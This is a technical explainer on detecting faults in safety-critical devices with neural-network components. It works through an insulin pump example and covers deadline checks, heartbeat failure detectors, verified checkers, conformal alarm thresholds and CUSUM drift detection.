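Stopping a pump that can no longer alert its user may be reasonable. But the Mobi also has audible alerts, so it seems possible to design the pump to report the suspected fault by sound and keep delivering insulin.

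Tandem wrote to customers on 6 October 2025 and asked them to update their software to version 7.9.0.2. The FDA placed the correction in its most serious recall class on 5 November. More than 17,700 pumps were affected, according to MedTech Dive. Mugglehead's *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps* dates the agency's public notice to 22 April, more than five months later. ItsRecalled lists a recall of version 7.9 over miscalculated glucose trends, so some users who updated may have replaced one fault with another.

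Tandem's t:slim X2 pump reacted the same way to a real fault in its speaker. The FDA notice lists 59 injuries and no deaths.

### Deadline checks on each output

Engineers can apply the same timing checks to every output of a neural network. AUTOSAR's deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints against a minimum and a maximum, and it also catches a second checkpoint that never comes. In the child's pump, the clock could start when a glucose reading arrives and stop when the new dose reaches the motor controller. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds and the network stops at 02:01. The next reading arrives at 02:05, and the pump detects the fault 10 seconds later. A minimum time is useful too. If the network normally takes 200 milliseconds and a dose comes back after two, some other part of the software has probably returned a stored answer without running the network. (All these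 times are illustrative.)

The clock has to start when the reading arrives. If it starts when the network begins computing, the check will miss any time the reading spent waiting in a queue.

Waiting is a particular problem when several programs share an accelerator, a chip for fast neural-network arithmetic. Many networks perform the same number of calculations for every input, so on a chip of their own they take almost the same time each run. On a shared chip, a run may wait behind another program's job or compete with it for memory. Any chip may also slow down when it gets hot. A language model's run time varies even on a chip of its own, because the model produces its output piece by piece and longer answers take longer.

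Suppose a car's camera delivers 20 frames a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. The network that detects obstacles needs 30 milliseconds. A second network on the same chip monitors the driver, which takes 25 milliseconds and can't be interrupted. Most of the time the chip is free and the obstacle result arrives after 30 milliseconds, so a test that reported only the average would show nothing wrong. But when the driver-monitoring network has just started, the obstacle result arrives after 55 milliseconds, too late for the frame.

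Engineers could give the obstacle network its own chip, or split the other job into pieces of at most 15 milliseconds, which would reduce the worst case to 45 milliseconds if the obstacle network always runs next. They can't lengthen the deadline just to stop the warnings, because the deadline is based on the hazard.

A single late output needn't trigger an alarm. The device can discard it, use a fallback for that cycle and count the miss. A Texas Instruments watchdog counts bad responses and signals a failure when the count reaches a limit set by the engineer. In Compliance Magazine describes a version in which correct timing gradually clears earlier errors, so that brief timing errors don't cause a reset. But if each good frame cancels a bad one, a network that is late on every second frame may never reach the limit, so engineers should also track the overall share of late outputs. Each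 tolerated miss delays detection by 50 milliseconds in the car and by five minutes in the pump, which is a large part of the 14-minute margin in the pump's budget.

### Time stamps that expose frozen inputs

A network can meet every deadline while working from old data. If the sensor's radio link fails at 02:00 and the pump's software keeps giving the network the last reading, the network will keep calculating doses on time, but for the child's glucose at 02:00.

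A time stamp on each reading reveals this. Before each run, the pump compares the stamp with the current time and rejects any reading more than, say, seven minutes old. The sensor has to attach the stamp when it takes the measurement. If the pump attaches it on receipt and a stuck buffer keeps repeating one reading, every copy will get a fresh time. Numbering the readings also helps, because a repeated number reveals a copy even when the two clocks disagree. An unchanged glucose value is much weaker evidence, because a sleeping child's glucose can stay level for a while.

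The network's output should include the time of the sensor reading it was based on, so that the motor controller can reject a new dose calculated from old data. Time stamps also reveal gaps in the readings, but the software still has to handle a gap correctly, which Tandem's version 7.9 did not. If a sensor freezes internally and puts new times on an old value, its readings will pass these checks.

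### Heartbeats between devices

A watchdog inside the pump can't alert the parent if the whole pump fails. The pump therefore sends the phone heartbeats, messages at regular intervals whose absence the phone treats as a sign of failure. As with a watchdog kick, the pump should send a heartbeat only when all its tasks have reported. If the radio chip sends heartbeats on its own, they will continue after the neural network has stopped, just as a timer interrupt can keep kicking a watchdog after other tasks have stopped.

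Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, worked out how quickly and how reliably heartbeats can reveal a crash. They use three measures:

- Detection time runs from the crash until the monitor suspects the component permanently.
- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is the time the monitor takes to correct a false suspicion.

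Measuring a failure detector's accuracy takes two numbers, how often it makes mistakes and how long they last, because the percentage of time it is right shows neither. Chen and colleagues compare two detectors that are each right 75% of the time, although one makes mistakes four times as often as the other. A parent whose phone rings at every false suspicion would care most about how often false suspicions occur. If a device switches to a fallback during each suspicion, how long they last matters as well.

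In the common method, the monitor starts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and suspects a crash if the timer runs out before the next one. Suppose the pump sends a heartbeat and immediately crashes, and the network delays that heartbeat by ten minutes. The phone may suspect a crash in the meantime, but it will withdraw the suspicion and restart the timer when the heartbeat arrives. The worst-case detection time is therefore the maximum message delay plus the timeout. Chen and colleagues note that in many systems the maximum delay is orders of magnitude longer than the average.

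Their own method times the phone's checks from when the pump sends each heartbeat. The pump sends a numbered heartbeat every *η* seconds, and the phone checks *δ* seconds after each sending time. If the phone has not received heartbeat *i* or a later one by the check for heartbeat *i*, it suspects a crash until one of these arrives, even if an earlier heartbeat turns up late.

If the pump crashes just after sending heartbeat *i*, the next one never comes, and the phone suspects a crash at the check for heartbeat *i* + 1. That check takes place *η* + *δ* seconds after the pump sent heartbeat *i*, so:

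*detection time ≤ η + δ*

The bound on detection time holds however long the network delays messages. Chen and colleagues also proved that no other method with the same heartbeat rate and detection bound is more likely to correctly report, at a random moment, that a working component is working.

Let *p* be the probability that a new false suspicion begins at a given check, and let *u*(*x*) be the probability that the phone suspects a working pump *x* seconds after a check. Then:

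*average mistake recurrence time = η / p*

*average mistake duration = (∫₀^η u(x) dx) / p*

This version of the method assumes that the pump and the phone have synchronised clocks. If the phone's clock were 30 seconds slow, the phone would detect a crash up to 30 seconds later than the bound allows. If the clock were several seconds fast, the phone might treat every heartbeat as too old and suspect a working pump all night. Chen developed a variant for unsynchronised clocks.

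### Why no timeout is perfect

If message delays have no upper limit, no finite timeout can catch every crash and avoid every false alarm. With a 60-second timeout, the phone can't distinguish a crashed pump from a working one whose heartbeats the network holds for 61 seconds, because it has received the same messages in both cases when the timeout runs out. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false when the pump is working, and if it stays silent, it misses the crash. A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because the network can delay a working pump's heartbeats even longer.

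*A literature review of failure detection* (Phan-Ba, 2015) summarises the theory, in which a detector is complete if it eventually suspects every crashed process and accurate if it never suspects a process before it fails. Some theoretical results require these properties only eventually. As Chen and colleagues point out, a detector that takes an hour to suspect a crashed process can meet such a requirement but be useless to an application with a deadline. Devices like the pump need a finite timeout, so their designers must either accept some false suspicions or use a connection with a guaranteed maximum delay and no lost messages, such as a dedicated wire.

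### One heartbeat a second

Suppose the pump sends a heartbeat every second, the network loses 1% of them independently of one another, and the rest arrive almost instantly. For a detection bound of three seconds, the shift *δ* is two seconds. By the time of each check, two heartbeats that would satisfy it have had time to arrive, and a third is only just leaving the pump. A false suspicion begins when both of the first two are lost and the one before them arrived:

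*p* = 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.000099

False suspicions occur on average once every 1/0.000099 seconds, or about 10,100 seconds, which is 8.6 times a day. With a five-second bound, a false suspicion requires four lost heartbeats in a row, and the average interval rises to about three years. The last column of the table shows the results if the network still loses 1% of all heartbeats, but in dropouts of ten seconds each.

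| Detection bound | Losses in a row needed | False suspicions, independent loss | False suspicions, ten-second dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2 | 8.6 a day | 86 a day |
| 4 seconds | 3 | One in 12 days | 86 a day |
| 5 seconds | 4 | One in 3.2 years | 86 a day |

If heartbeats are lost independently, a tiny change in the shift can greatly change the rate of false suspicions. Lengthening the shift from 2 to 2.1 seconds gives the third heartbeat time to arrive before the check, which cuts false suspicions from 8.6 a day to one in 12 days. An example from Chen and colleagues uses the same effect. They require detection within 30 seconds and at most one mistake a month, on a network with 1% loss and an average delay of 0.02 seconds. Their procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a shift of 20.03 seconds, slightly more than two intervals.

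Dropouts invalidate these figures because the losses are no longer independent. If the 1% loss comes entirely from ten-second dropouts, there are about 86 of them a day, totaling 864 seconds. Each loses ten heartbeats in a row, more than enough to cause a false suspicion at any bound in the table. At a five-second bound, false suspicions become about 100,000 times as frequent, although the average loss rate hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence holds in practice only if the heartbeats are far enough apart.

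They also suggest estimating loss and delay from recent heartbeats and adjusting the settings as conditions change. That helps when a network gets gradually busier, but an hour without problems doesn't help predict a sudden dropout. To avoid false suspicions, an engineer needs to measure how long dropouts last as well as how many messages the network loses.

A bound must be just over 11 seconds to outlast a ten-second dropout. The child's pump can easily tolerate that delay, and could probably wait a minute or two before waking the parent. A car that has 0.7 seconds before a collision can't wait that long, so its critical parts need a connection without such dropouts.

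### A wrong answer on time

These checks cover whether a component is running, how fast it runs, the order of its steps and the age of its data, but not whether its answer is right. Barr made a similar point about the Camry, where the system could not distinguish a corrupted throttle command from a driver pressing the accelerator.

At 02:00, the network in the child's pump starts setting doses several times too large. It uses a fresh reading and finishes well within its ten-second limit. The program performs every step in order, all its tasks report, and the phone receives a heartbeat every second. The watchdog does not fire, so the pump also needs a monitor that checks the doses.

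## Detecting wrong outputs from an AI component that runs normally

When the pump's network sets too large a dose at 02:00, the pump has no right answer to compare it with. If the pump could calculate the right dose for certain, it wouldn't need the network. Most AI systems have the same problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so monitors have to rely on indirect signs. Some signs appear only in accuracy measured over many cases, which takes far longer than one night. To judge a single decision as it is made, a monitor can examine the output, the input, the conditions of use, the network's internal values or a second system's answer.

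### Limits on range and rate

The simplest monitor compares each output with fixed limits. A range limit sets the smallest and largest values allowed, and a rate limit restricts how much the value can change in a given time. Neither depends on how the network works. The comparison takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the pump can block a dose before delivering any of it.

Suppose the child normally gets 0.05 units of insulin every five minutes overnight, and the faulty network sets 0.15. (All doses in this section are illustrative.) A limit of 0.5 units on a single dose would never trigger. A limit on the running total, such as 0.8 units in any hour, works better. Normal doses total 0.6 units an hour, and the faulty doses raise this to 0.7 at 02:00 and 0.8 at 02:05. The 02:10 dose would bring the total to 0.9, so the pump refuses it and raises the alarm.

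The alarm misses smaller errors. A fault that increases every dose by 25% raises the hourly total to only 0.75 units, so the alarm never sounds. Over eight hours, the child would still get 1.2 units too much, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL if one unit lowers it by 100. Lowering the limit to 0.7 units would catch this fault, but the pump would then block larger doses that the child sometimes needs, for example after a late meal. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that plausibility tests miss faults that leave a system in a physically plausible state.

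Similar checks exist for networks that find objects in images. A monitor can flag an object of an impossible size, or one that disappears from one frame and returns in the next. The monitor has to be designed for the task, and it can't flag an object that the network never detected.

### A simple checker that can overrule the network

A limit on the dose doesn't take the child's glucose into account. A checker can use the glucose level and still be short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. The network calculates each dose, and the checker either allows it or switches the pump to a fallback, such as the fixed insulin schedule. Control engineers call this a simplex architecture.

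Suppose the checker calculates how much of the insulin given to the child beyond the normal amount has yet to act. It multiplies this by 100 mg/dL per unit, subtracts the result from the current glucose to get a prediction, and blocks any dose that would bring the prediction below 70. The child's glucose is 134 at 02:00. Each faulty dose contains 0.1 units too much, which lowers the prediction by 10. Six doses bring it to 74. The seventh, at 02:30, would bring it to 64, so the checker blocks it and switches to the fixed schedule. An alarm at 02:30 would be too late for the parent to prevent harm, but the checker has already kept the child's glucose above 70.

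The proof covers the program and its formula, but not the child's response to insulin. After a day of swimming, the child may be more sensitive, so that one unit lowers glucose by 150. The same six doses would then bring glucose down to 44, even though the checker met its specification. A cautious designer would use 150 in the formula from the start. The checker would then refuse the fifth dose, at 02:20, but on ordinary nights it would also refuse some safe doses.

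This approach depends on having a simple rule for what is dangerous. Insulin doses have one, at least roughly, so a short program can refuse a dangerous dose. Complex image tasks may have none, because there is no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks for them, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. For example, nobody knows how to write a short program that finds a faint bleed in a brain scan.

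### Comparison with a second sensor or model

If the child wears two glucose sensors and one reads 134 while the other reads 80, the pump can detect within one reading that something is wrong, but it can't identify which sensor is correct. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, or the pump could wake the parent to do a finger-prick test. Two sensors of the same make may also fail together, for example in hot conditions.

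A second model can check an AI component's answer in a similar way. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, built at Stanford for software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The monitor uses five neural networks of different designs, trained on the same task as the software. Each network classifies every scan as showing bleeding or not, and the number that agree with the software is used as a measure of confidence in its answer. The monitor needs only the scan and the software's answer, so it works with commercial products whose internals are secret.

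The team tested it on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared commercial product:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 20% of the scans, but on only 8.5% of those where all five networks agreed with it. Disagreement therefore helped identify errors, and it occurred on 77% of the scans the product got wrong. But an alarm at every disagreement would have sounded for 45% of scans, and about two-thirds of those alarms would have been false.

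Fang and colleagues therefore chose stricter thresholds. When the product reports a bleed, the monitor warns the radiologist to be less confident in the result if no more than two of the five networks agree with it. When the product reports no bleed, the monitor gives this warning only if all five networks disagree. The warnings were most useful for reported bleeds. In a population where 5% of patients have a bleed, the warnings raised accuracy on these reports by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For reports of no bleed in the same population, accuracy rose by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Both gains assume that the radiologist correctly reads every scan the monitor flags, which is optimistic.

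The five networks also need thousands of labelled scans for training, and a new set for each medical task. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and racial group. A hospital would need to test the monitor on its own patients before relying on it.

### Operating conditions, unusual inputs and likely failures

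Researchers often treat an unusual input as if it were a wrong answer. A network can handle an unusual input correctly, though, and it can fail on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues separate three kinds of monitor:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is in use under the conditions its designers specified, known as its operational design domain. It usually applies fixed rules to data from other sensors.
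- An unusual-input monitor checks whether the input differs from the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is about to fail, or has failed, on this input. It uses the network's internal values or its output, so it has to wait until the network has at least partly processed the input.

In the child's pump, the first might check the child's age and whether the sensor is within its approved wear period. The second might flag a pattern of glucose readings unlike any in the training data. The third might compare the network's internal values with those it produced when its doses were right.

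Dario and colleagues built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-conditions monitor used the aircraft's position and angles to check that it was on a normal landing approach. It couldn't check the weather, which was part of the specified conditions, because the dataset had no weather records. The unusual-input monitor measured four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope monitor recorded the range of internal values the network produced during correct detections, and rejected detections whose values fell outside that range.

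They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network was wrong on about 20% of the images, by a strict standard that counted a poorly placed outline as an error. The table gives the results per 1,000 images, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
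|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 202 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 156 | 19.6% |
| Unusual inputs | 41 | 150 | 161 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 40 | 66 | 162 | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model scope | 74 | 203 | 127 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 105 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors removed 97 errors per 1,000 images, almost half the total, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the monitors rejected 408 of every 1,000 images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 82 errors, only about 15 fewer. Answers that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time, hardly better than with no monitor. Adding the unusual-input monitor to the other two rejected 108 more right answers per 1,000 images without making the accepted answers any more reliable.

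These figures count some of the operating-conditions monitor's correct rejections as false. If the aircraft is outside its normal approach, the monitor should reject the image even when the network happens to find the runway. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and the network was small. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

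The unusual-input monitor did much better in a second experiment, on images altered with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 816 of 1,000 images, and the monitor caught all 816, but only because it rejected every image, including the 184 that the network got right. Rejecting them all is acceptable if such images are rare, as Dario and colleagues argue. A pilot can take over when the camera fails. But if fog is common at an airport, the landing system would often be unavailable there.

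Frosted-glass blur was harder to detect. At medium strength, it made the network wrong on 386 of 1,000 images, and the unusual-input monitor caught only 60 of those errors. The blur apparently changed the four properties too little to trigger the monitor.

### The network's own confidence

Many networks give a confidence score with each answer, and a monitor can reject answers whose score is too low. This check takes the least computation, because the network already produces the score with the answer. However, a network can be both confident and wrong, and Dario and colleagues note that deep networks often are. The same learned parameters produce the score and the answer, so an input that leads to a wrong answer may also lead to a high score.

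Other methods estimate uncertainty separately. One, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The extra runs take time, and the method needs access to the network's internals, which hospitals don't have for commercial products. A dosing network that outputs only a number has no confidence score, so its designers would have to train it to give a range of doses as well.

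A confidence score can also be accurate on average and still be useless for detecting errors. If a language model answers 100 medical questions, gets 90 right, and states 90% confidence every time, its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help anyone find the ten wrong answers. To flag errors, confidence has to be lower when the model is wrong than when it is right. A language model also generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its answer, not by measuring its reliability, so a hospital has to test that confidence against known answers before using it as a warning.

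According to the policy brief by Fang and colleagues, doctors are more likely to use an AI system's output when it gives clear information about its confidence. A wrong answer with a high confidence score can therefore do more harm than one with no score.

### Setting an alarm threshold from recorded failures

Many of these monitors produce a score and sound an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually try several thresholds on test data and choose one that seems to work, but that doesn't give a guarantee. Luo and colleagues point out that catching all 30 dangerous situations in a test does not prove that a warning system misses fewer than 5%. A system that missed exactly 5% would still catch all 30 about one time in five.

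Luo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold by ranking past scores. Suppose the pump's manufacturer has recorded 99 failures of the dosing network, and the monitor has given each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The five lowest scores are 12, 15, 19, 22 and 26. The manufacturer sets the alarm to sound for any score of 26 or above.

Now a new failure occurs. Place its score among the 99 others and rank all 100 from lowest to highest. If nothing distinguishes the new failure from the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The monitor misses it only if its score is below 26, which puts it in one of the lowest five places. The chance of a miss is therefore 5 in 100. Tied scores can only reduce this, because a score equal to the threshold triggers the alarm. In general, with *N* recorded failures and the threshold at the *k*-th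 lowest score:

*chance of missing a new failure ≤ k / (N + 1)*

The result holds for any score distribution and any monitor quality, but the number of recorded failures limits how low a miss rate the manufacturer can promise. With 99 failures, the strictest possible promise is 1%, which requires setting the threshold at the lowest score, 12. A promise of 5% requires at least 19 failures.

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 failures the manufacturer might have collected. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the standard version of the method, the true rate for one particular set varies around the average according to a known formula. For 99 failures, the formula gives a 90% chance that the true miss rate is between about 2% and 9%. With 999 failures and the threshold at the 50th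 lowest score, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on recorded driving scenes, where the system had to warn of another car coming too close. They used only about 50 to 70 dangerous examples to set the threshold, and the miss rate stayed within the bound. On one of the two datasets, well under 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. In a second test, the system had to predict when a robot would fail to pick up an object. It missed 5% of failures, as intended, and gave false alarms for 11% of successful picks.

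A warning that comes too late should also count as a miss. Feldman and colleagues count a failure as caught even if the warning comes only when the robot reaches an unsafe state. For the child's pump, that could be 03:00, but in the example the parent must know by 02:30. The parent may need five minutes to wake, and the message may take another minute to arrive, so the monitor has to flag the fault by 02:24. The manufacturer should therefore score each recorded failure by the highest suspicion it reached in its first 24 minutes, so that the 5% bound covers late alarms as well as absent ones. Feldman and colleagues similarly suggest labeling a state from several steps before the failure as unsafe.

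### Why a new kind of failure breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the scores of all 100 failures, including the new one, are equally likely to occur in any order. Failures that occur independently under unchanging conditions meet this requirement.

The monitor may miss a new kind of failure far more often than the kinds already recorded. Suppose all 99 recorded failures followed sensor errors, to which the monitor gives high suspicion scores. After a software update, the network begins to give too much insulin after exercise, even though the sensor readings are normal. These failures might all score below the alarm threshold of 12. If they make up one in five future failures and the monitor misses them all, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 24% (5% of the familiar four-fifths, plus all of the new fifth).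 The manufacturer could not foresee this from the 99 records.

Like reports to the FDA, the manufacturer's records may leave out wrong doses that looked plausible. The 5% bound then applies only to noticeable failures, which a monitor is most likely to catch anyway. Feldman and colleagues suggest collecting failures in simulation, which avoids waiting for children to be harmed, but simulated failures have to resemble real ones for the bound to hold.

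The driving and robot tests can't show how serious this problem is. Luo and colleagues shuffled their data at random before dividing it into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing, which makes the two parts exchangeable by design. The tests confirm that the mathematics works, but not that a threshold set in Boston in summer would hold in another city in winter. Luo and colleagues reply that a manufacturer can set a new threshold after conditions change, because the method needs so few examples. That is reasonable for a robot that drops parcels, but even 20 new failures may be too many for a child's pump, and someone first has to notice that conditions have changed.

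The bound is also an average over all failures. A monitor could miss 1% of failures affecting teenagers and 20% of those affecting small children, and still average under 5% if most of the recorded failures affected teenagers. Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. A pump manufacturer is like the fleet company, because one faulty update could cause the same missed failure in thousands of homes on the same night.

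### False alarms need their own bound

The 99 failures don't show how the monitor scores ordinary doses. The pump sets 96 doses in an eight-hour night, so the parent can expect about one false alarm a night if 1% of ordinary doses score 26 or more, and nearly ten if 10% do. The 5% bound on misses holds in both cases.

A manufacturer who advertises only a guaranteed miss rate has not shown that its monitor can detect anything. When Luo and colleagues replaced the robot's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound because the monitor sounded the alarm almost all the time. The false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

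Feldman and colleagues scored each state of a small drone by comparing it with recorded states. A state is suspicious if it is close to a recorded failure and far from recorded safe flight. This score gave fewer false alarms than distance from recorded failures alone. Distance from safe flight alone did badly, because a new flight could start far from any recorded one and still be safe. The unusual-input monitor for the runway images had the same weakness.

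Several recent robot monitors instead set the threshold from successful runs, which are much easier to collect than failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that takes the highest score from each successful run. For the pump, the manufacturer would record 99 ordinary nights, note the highest suspicion score from each, and set the alarm to sound only when a score exceeds all 99. If the next ordinary night is exchangeable with these, the chance of any false alarm during it is at most 1 in 100. This bound covers the whole night, so it doesn't grow with the number of doses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold vary during the run, because scores naturally rise and fall as a task proceeds.

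These bounds have the opposite gap, because they limit false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that never sounds an alarm would meet any of them. They also rest on the same kind of assumption. The guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that such guarantees don't strictly hold in use, because hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change how they behave. *SAFECAST* (2026) focuses on detecting failures under changed conditions.

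One threshold may not satisfy both bounds. In the example, the alarm must sound for every score of 26 or above to miss at most 5% of failures. If the highest score on the 99 ordinary nights was 60, the alarm must sound only above 60 to keep false alarms to one night in 100. More data won't resolve this conflict if ordinary nights and real failures often get the same scores. The manufacturer then has to find a better score, accept more false alarms, or accept more misses and rely on another safeguard.

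### Shared blind spots

One objection to using one learned model to check another is that both may fail on the same inputs. The brain-bleed study's counts allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. The commercial product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, or 40%, and all five monitoring networks agreed with it on 117 of those misses. If each network had also missed 40% of bleeds, but independently of the product and of each other, all five would have agreed with the product on only about six.

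The five networks had different designs, but a faint bleed is hard for any of them to detect. They were also all trained on the same public collection of scans, and the product's maker hasn't disclosed whether it used that collection. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. They suggest training the monitor on artificial examples of difficult cases.

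Combining different kinds of monitor is the usual suggestion, and the runway experiment gives it some support. With medium frosted-glass blur, the unusual-input monitor caught 60 errors per 1,000 images and the model-scope monitor caught 62. Together they caught 112, so only about ten were caught by both. A monitor that depends on the network it checks can miss most of that network's errors. Under the strongest noise, the model-scope monitor, which used the network's internal values, caught only 47 of the 816 errors, while the four simple image properties were enough to catch them all. But combining different monitors doesn't guarantee coverage, since the two together still missed about 70% of the errors on the blurred images.

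Simplicity also helps because the pump's verified checker has learned nothing from data, so it can't have picked up the network's mistakes. But it uses the same glucose sensor as the network. If the sensor reads 134 when the child's glucose is 80, the checker will still pass six faulty doses, and the child's glucose could fall to 20. Only a second sensor or a finger-prick test could reveal that error.

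An engineer can multiply the miss rates of two monitors only if their misses are independent. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would then together miss 1%, but they would together miss as many as 10% if both missed the same failures. The safe figure for a guarantee is 10% until the manufacturer has run both monitors on the same recorded failures and counted how many both missed.

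## Detecting slow loss of accuracy

Monitors that check one decision at a time can flag a dose or a diagnosis that looks wrong. They are little help when a component's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, because each error may look just like the earlier ones. It takes many cases to notice the increase.

The usual cause of slow accuracy loss is drift. A hospital buys a new scanner, starts to see older patients, or changes how its doctors treat a disease, and the model becomes less accurate over the following weeks even though it has not changed. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, also counts changes in routine as a cause. For example, if staff begin to enter a test result later in the day, the model may have to predict without it.

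### Changed inputs and changed answers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which pneumonia patients will need intensive care. One year a university opens nearby, and the hospital sees many more young adults. The model's inputs have changed, but if it is just as accurate for young adults, its overall accuracy has not fallen. The next year the hospital adopts a better treatment. Patients arrive with the same ages, symptoms and blood tests as before, but fewer of them need intensive care, so more of the model's warnings are false.

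The influx of students is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the right answer stays the same. The new treatment causes concept drift, in which that relation changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also lists label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but patients with that outcome look the same as before.

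A monitor that watches only the inputs would raise an alarm about the students but not about the treatment. Even when an input change matters, its size is a poor guide to the harm. In an example from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a fault that wipes out a whole group of input columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one other input may do serious damage.

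Better statistics can't reveal a change in the treatment if the inputs look the same. A fixed model then gives the same outputs and confidence scores, so the monitor receives identical data whether or not the treatment has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in simulations of pure concept drift, where every indirect measure of trouble showed exactly zero change. To detect the change, the hospital needs labels, which are confirmed right answers to compare with the model's.

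Input monitoring is still useful because it can reveal a new scanner on the first day. But the hospital should treat an input alarm as a reason to check the model's accuracy, and should also check accuracy when there is no alarm.

### Counting errors with CUSUM

With labels, the hospital could simply calculate the error rate every month. But a bad week at the end of a good month would hardly show, and a short run of bad luck could look like a decline. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids having to choose a period. It keeps a running score of the evidence that the error rate has risen. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) sets out the procedure:

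1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each new case, divide the probability of the result after the change by its probability before the change, and add the natural logarithm of that ratio to the score.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

As an illustration, suppose a scan-reading model normally has a 5% error rate, and the hospital wants to know if that rate rises to 10%. An error is twice as likely after the change, so each one adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, to the running total. A correct answer is slightly less likely, so each one adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054.

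| Case | Model's answer | Added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.054 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.693 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.054 | 0.64 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.054 | 0.59 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.693 | 1.28 |
| 6 | Wrong | +0.693 | 1.97 |

About 13 correct answers cancel the effect of one error on the score. The system normally gives 19 correct answers for every error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. If the error rate rises to 10%, it gives only nine, and the score climbs by about 0.21 every ten cases.

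Without the reset, a year of good results at 50 cases a day would leave the score at about −300, and it would then take almost ten months of bad results to return to zero.

The hospital also has to decide in advance how large a decline to detect. With these settings, the score has no upward trend until the error rate passes about 7.2%. If errors rose to 7% and stayed there, only a chance cluster of errors would set off the alarm. With the threshold of 9.21 calculated below, that would take about ten weeks on average at 50 cases a day, compared with about nine days for a rise to 10%. A hospital that considers 7% unacceptable needs to design the score for a smaller rise.

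### How long detection takes

Such a detector has two performance measures. The average time between false alarms, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the average run length to false alarm, is the average number of cases until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of cases from the change to the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both.

For a long average time between false alarms, *γ* cases, a first-order result links the two:

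*expected detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the results after the change are from those before it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains it as the average evidence that each case supplies once the change has happened. In the scan example:

*D* = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

After the change, the CUSUM score rises by an average of 0.0207 per case. If the hospital accepts one false alarm per 10,000 cases, the score has to reach ln(10,000), or 9.21. That takes about 450 confirmed cases (9.21 / 0.0207), or nine days at 50 a day.

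Because the formula uses a logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 110 cases to the delay. Small declines take much longer to detect. A rise from 5% to 6% has a divergence of about 0.001, so the formula gives a delay of more than 9,000 cases, or about six months. By contrast, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates a divergence of about 3.5 for the point where a language model starts to make things up, so each word or word fragment carries about 170 times as much evidence as one scan in the earlier example.

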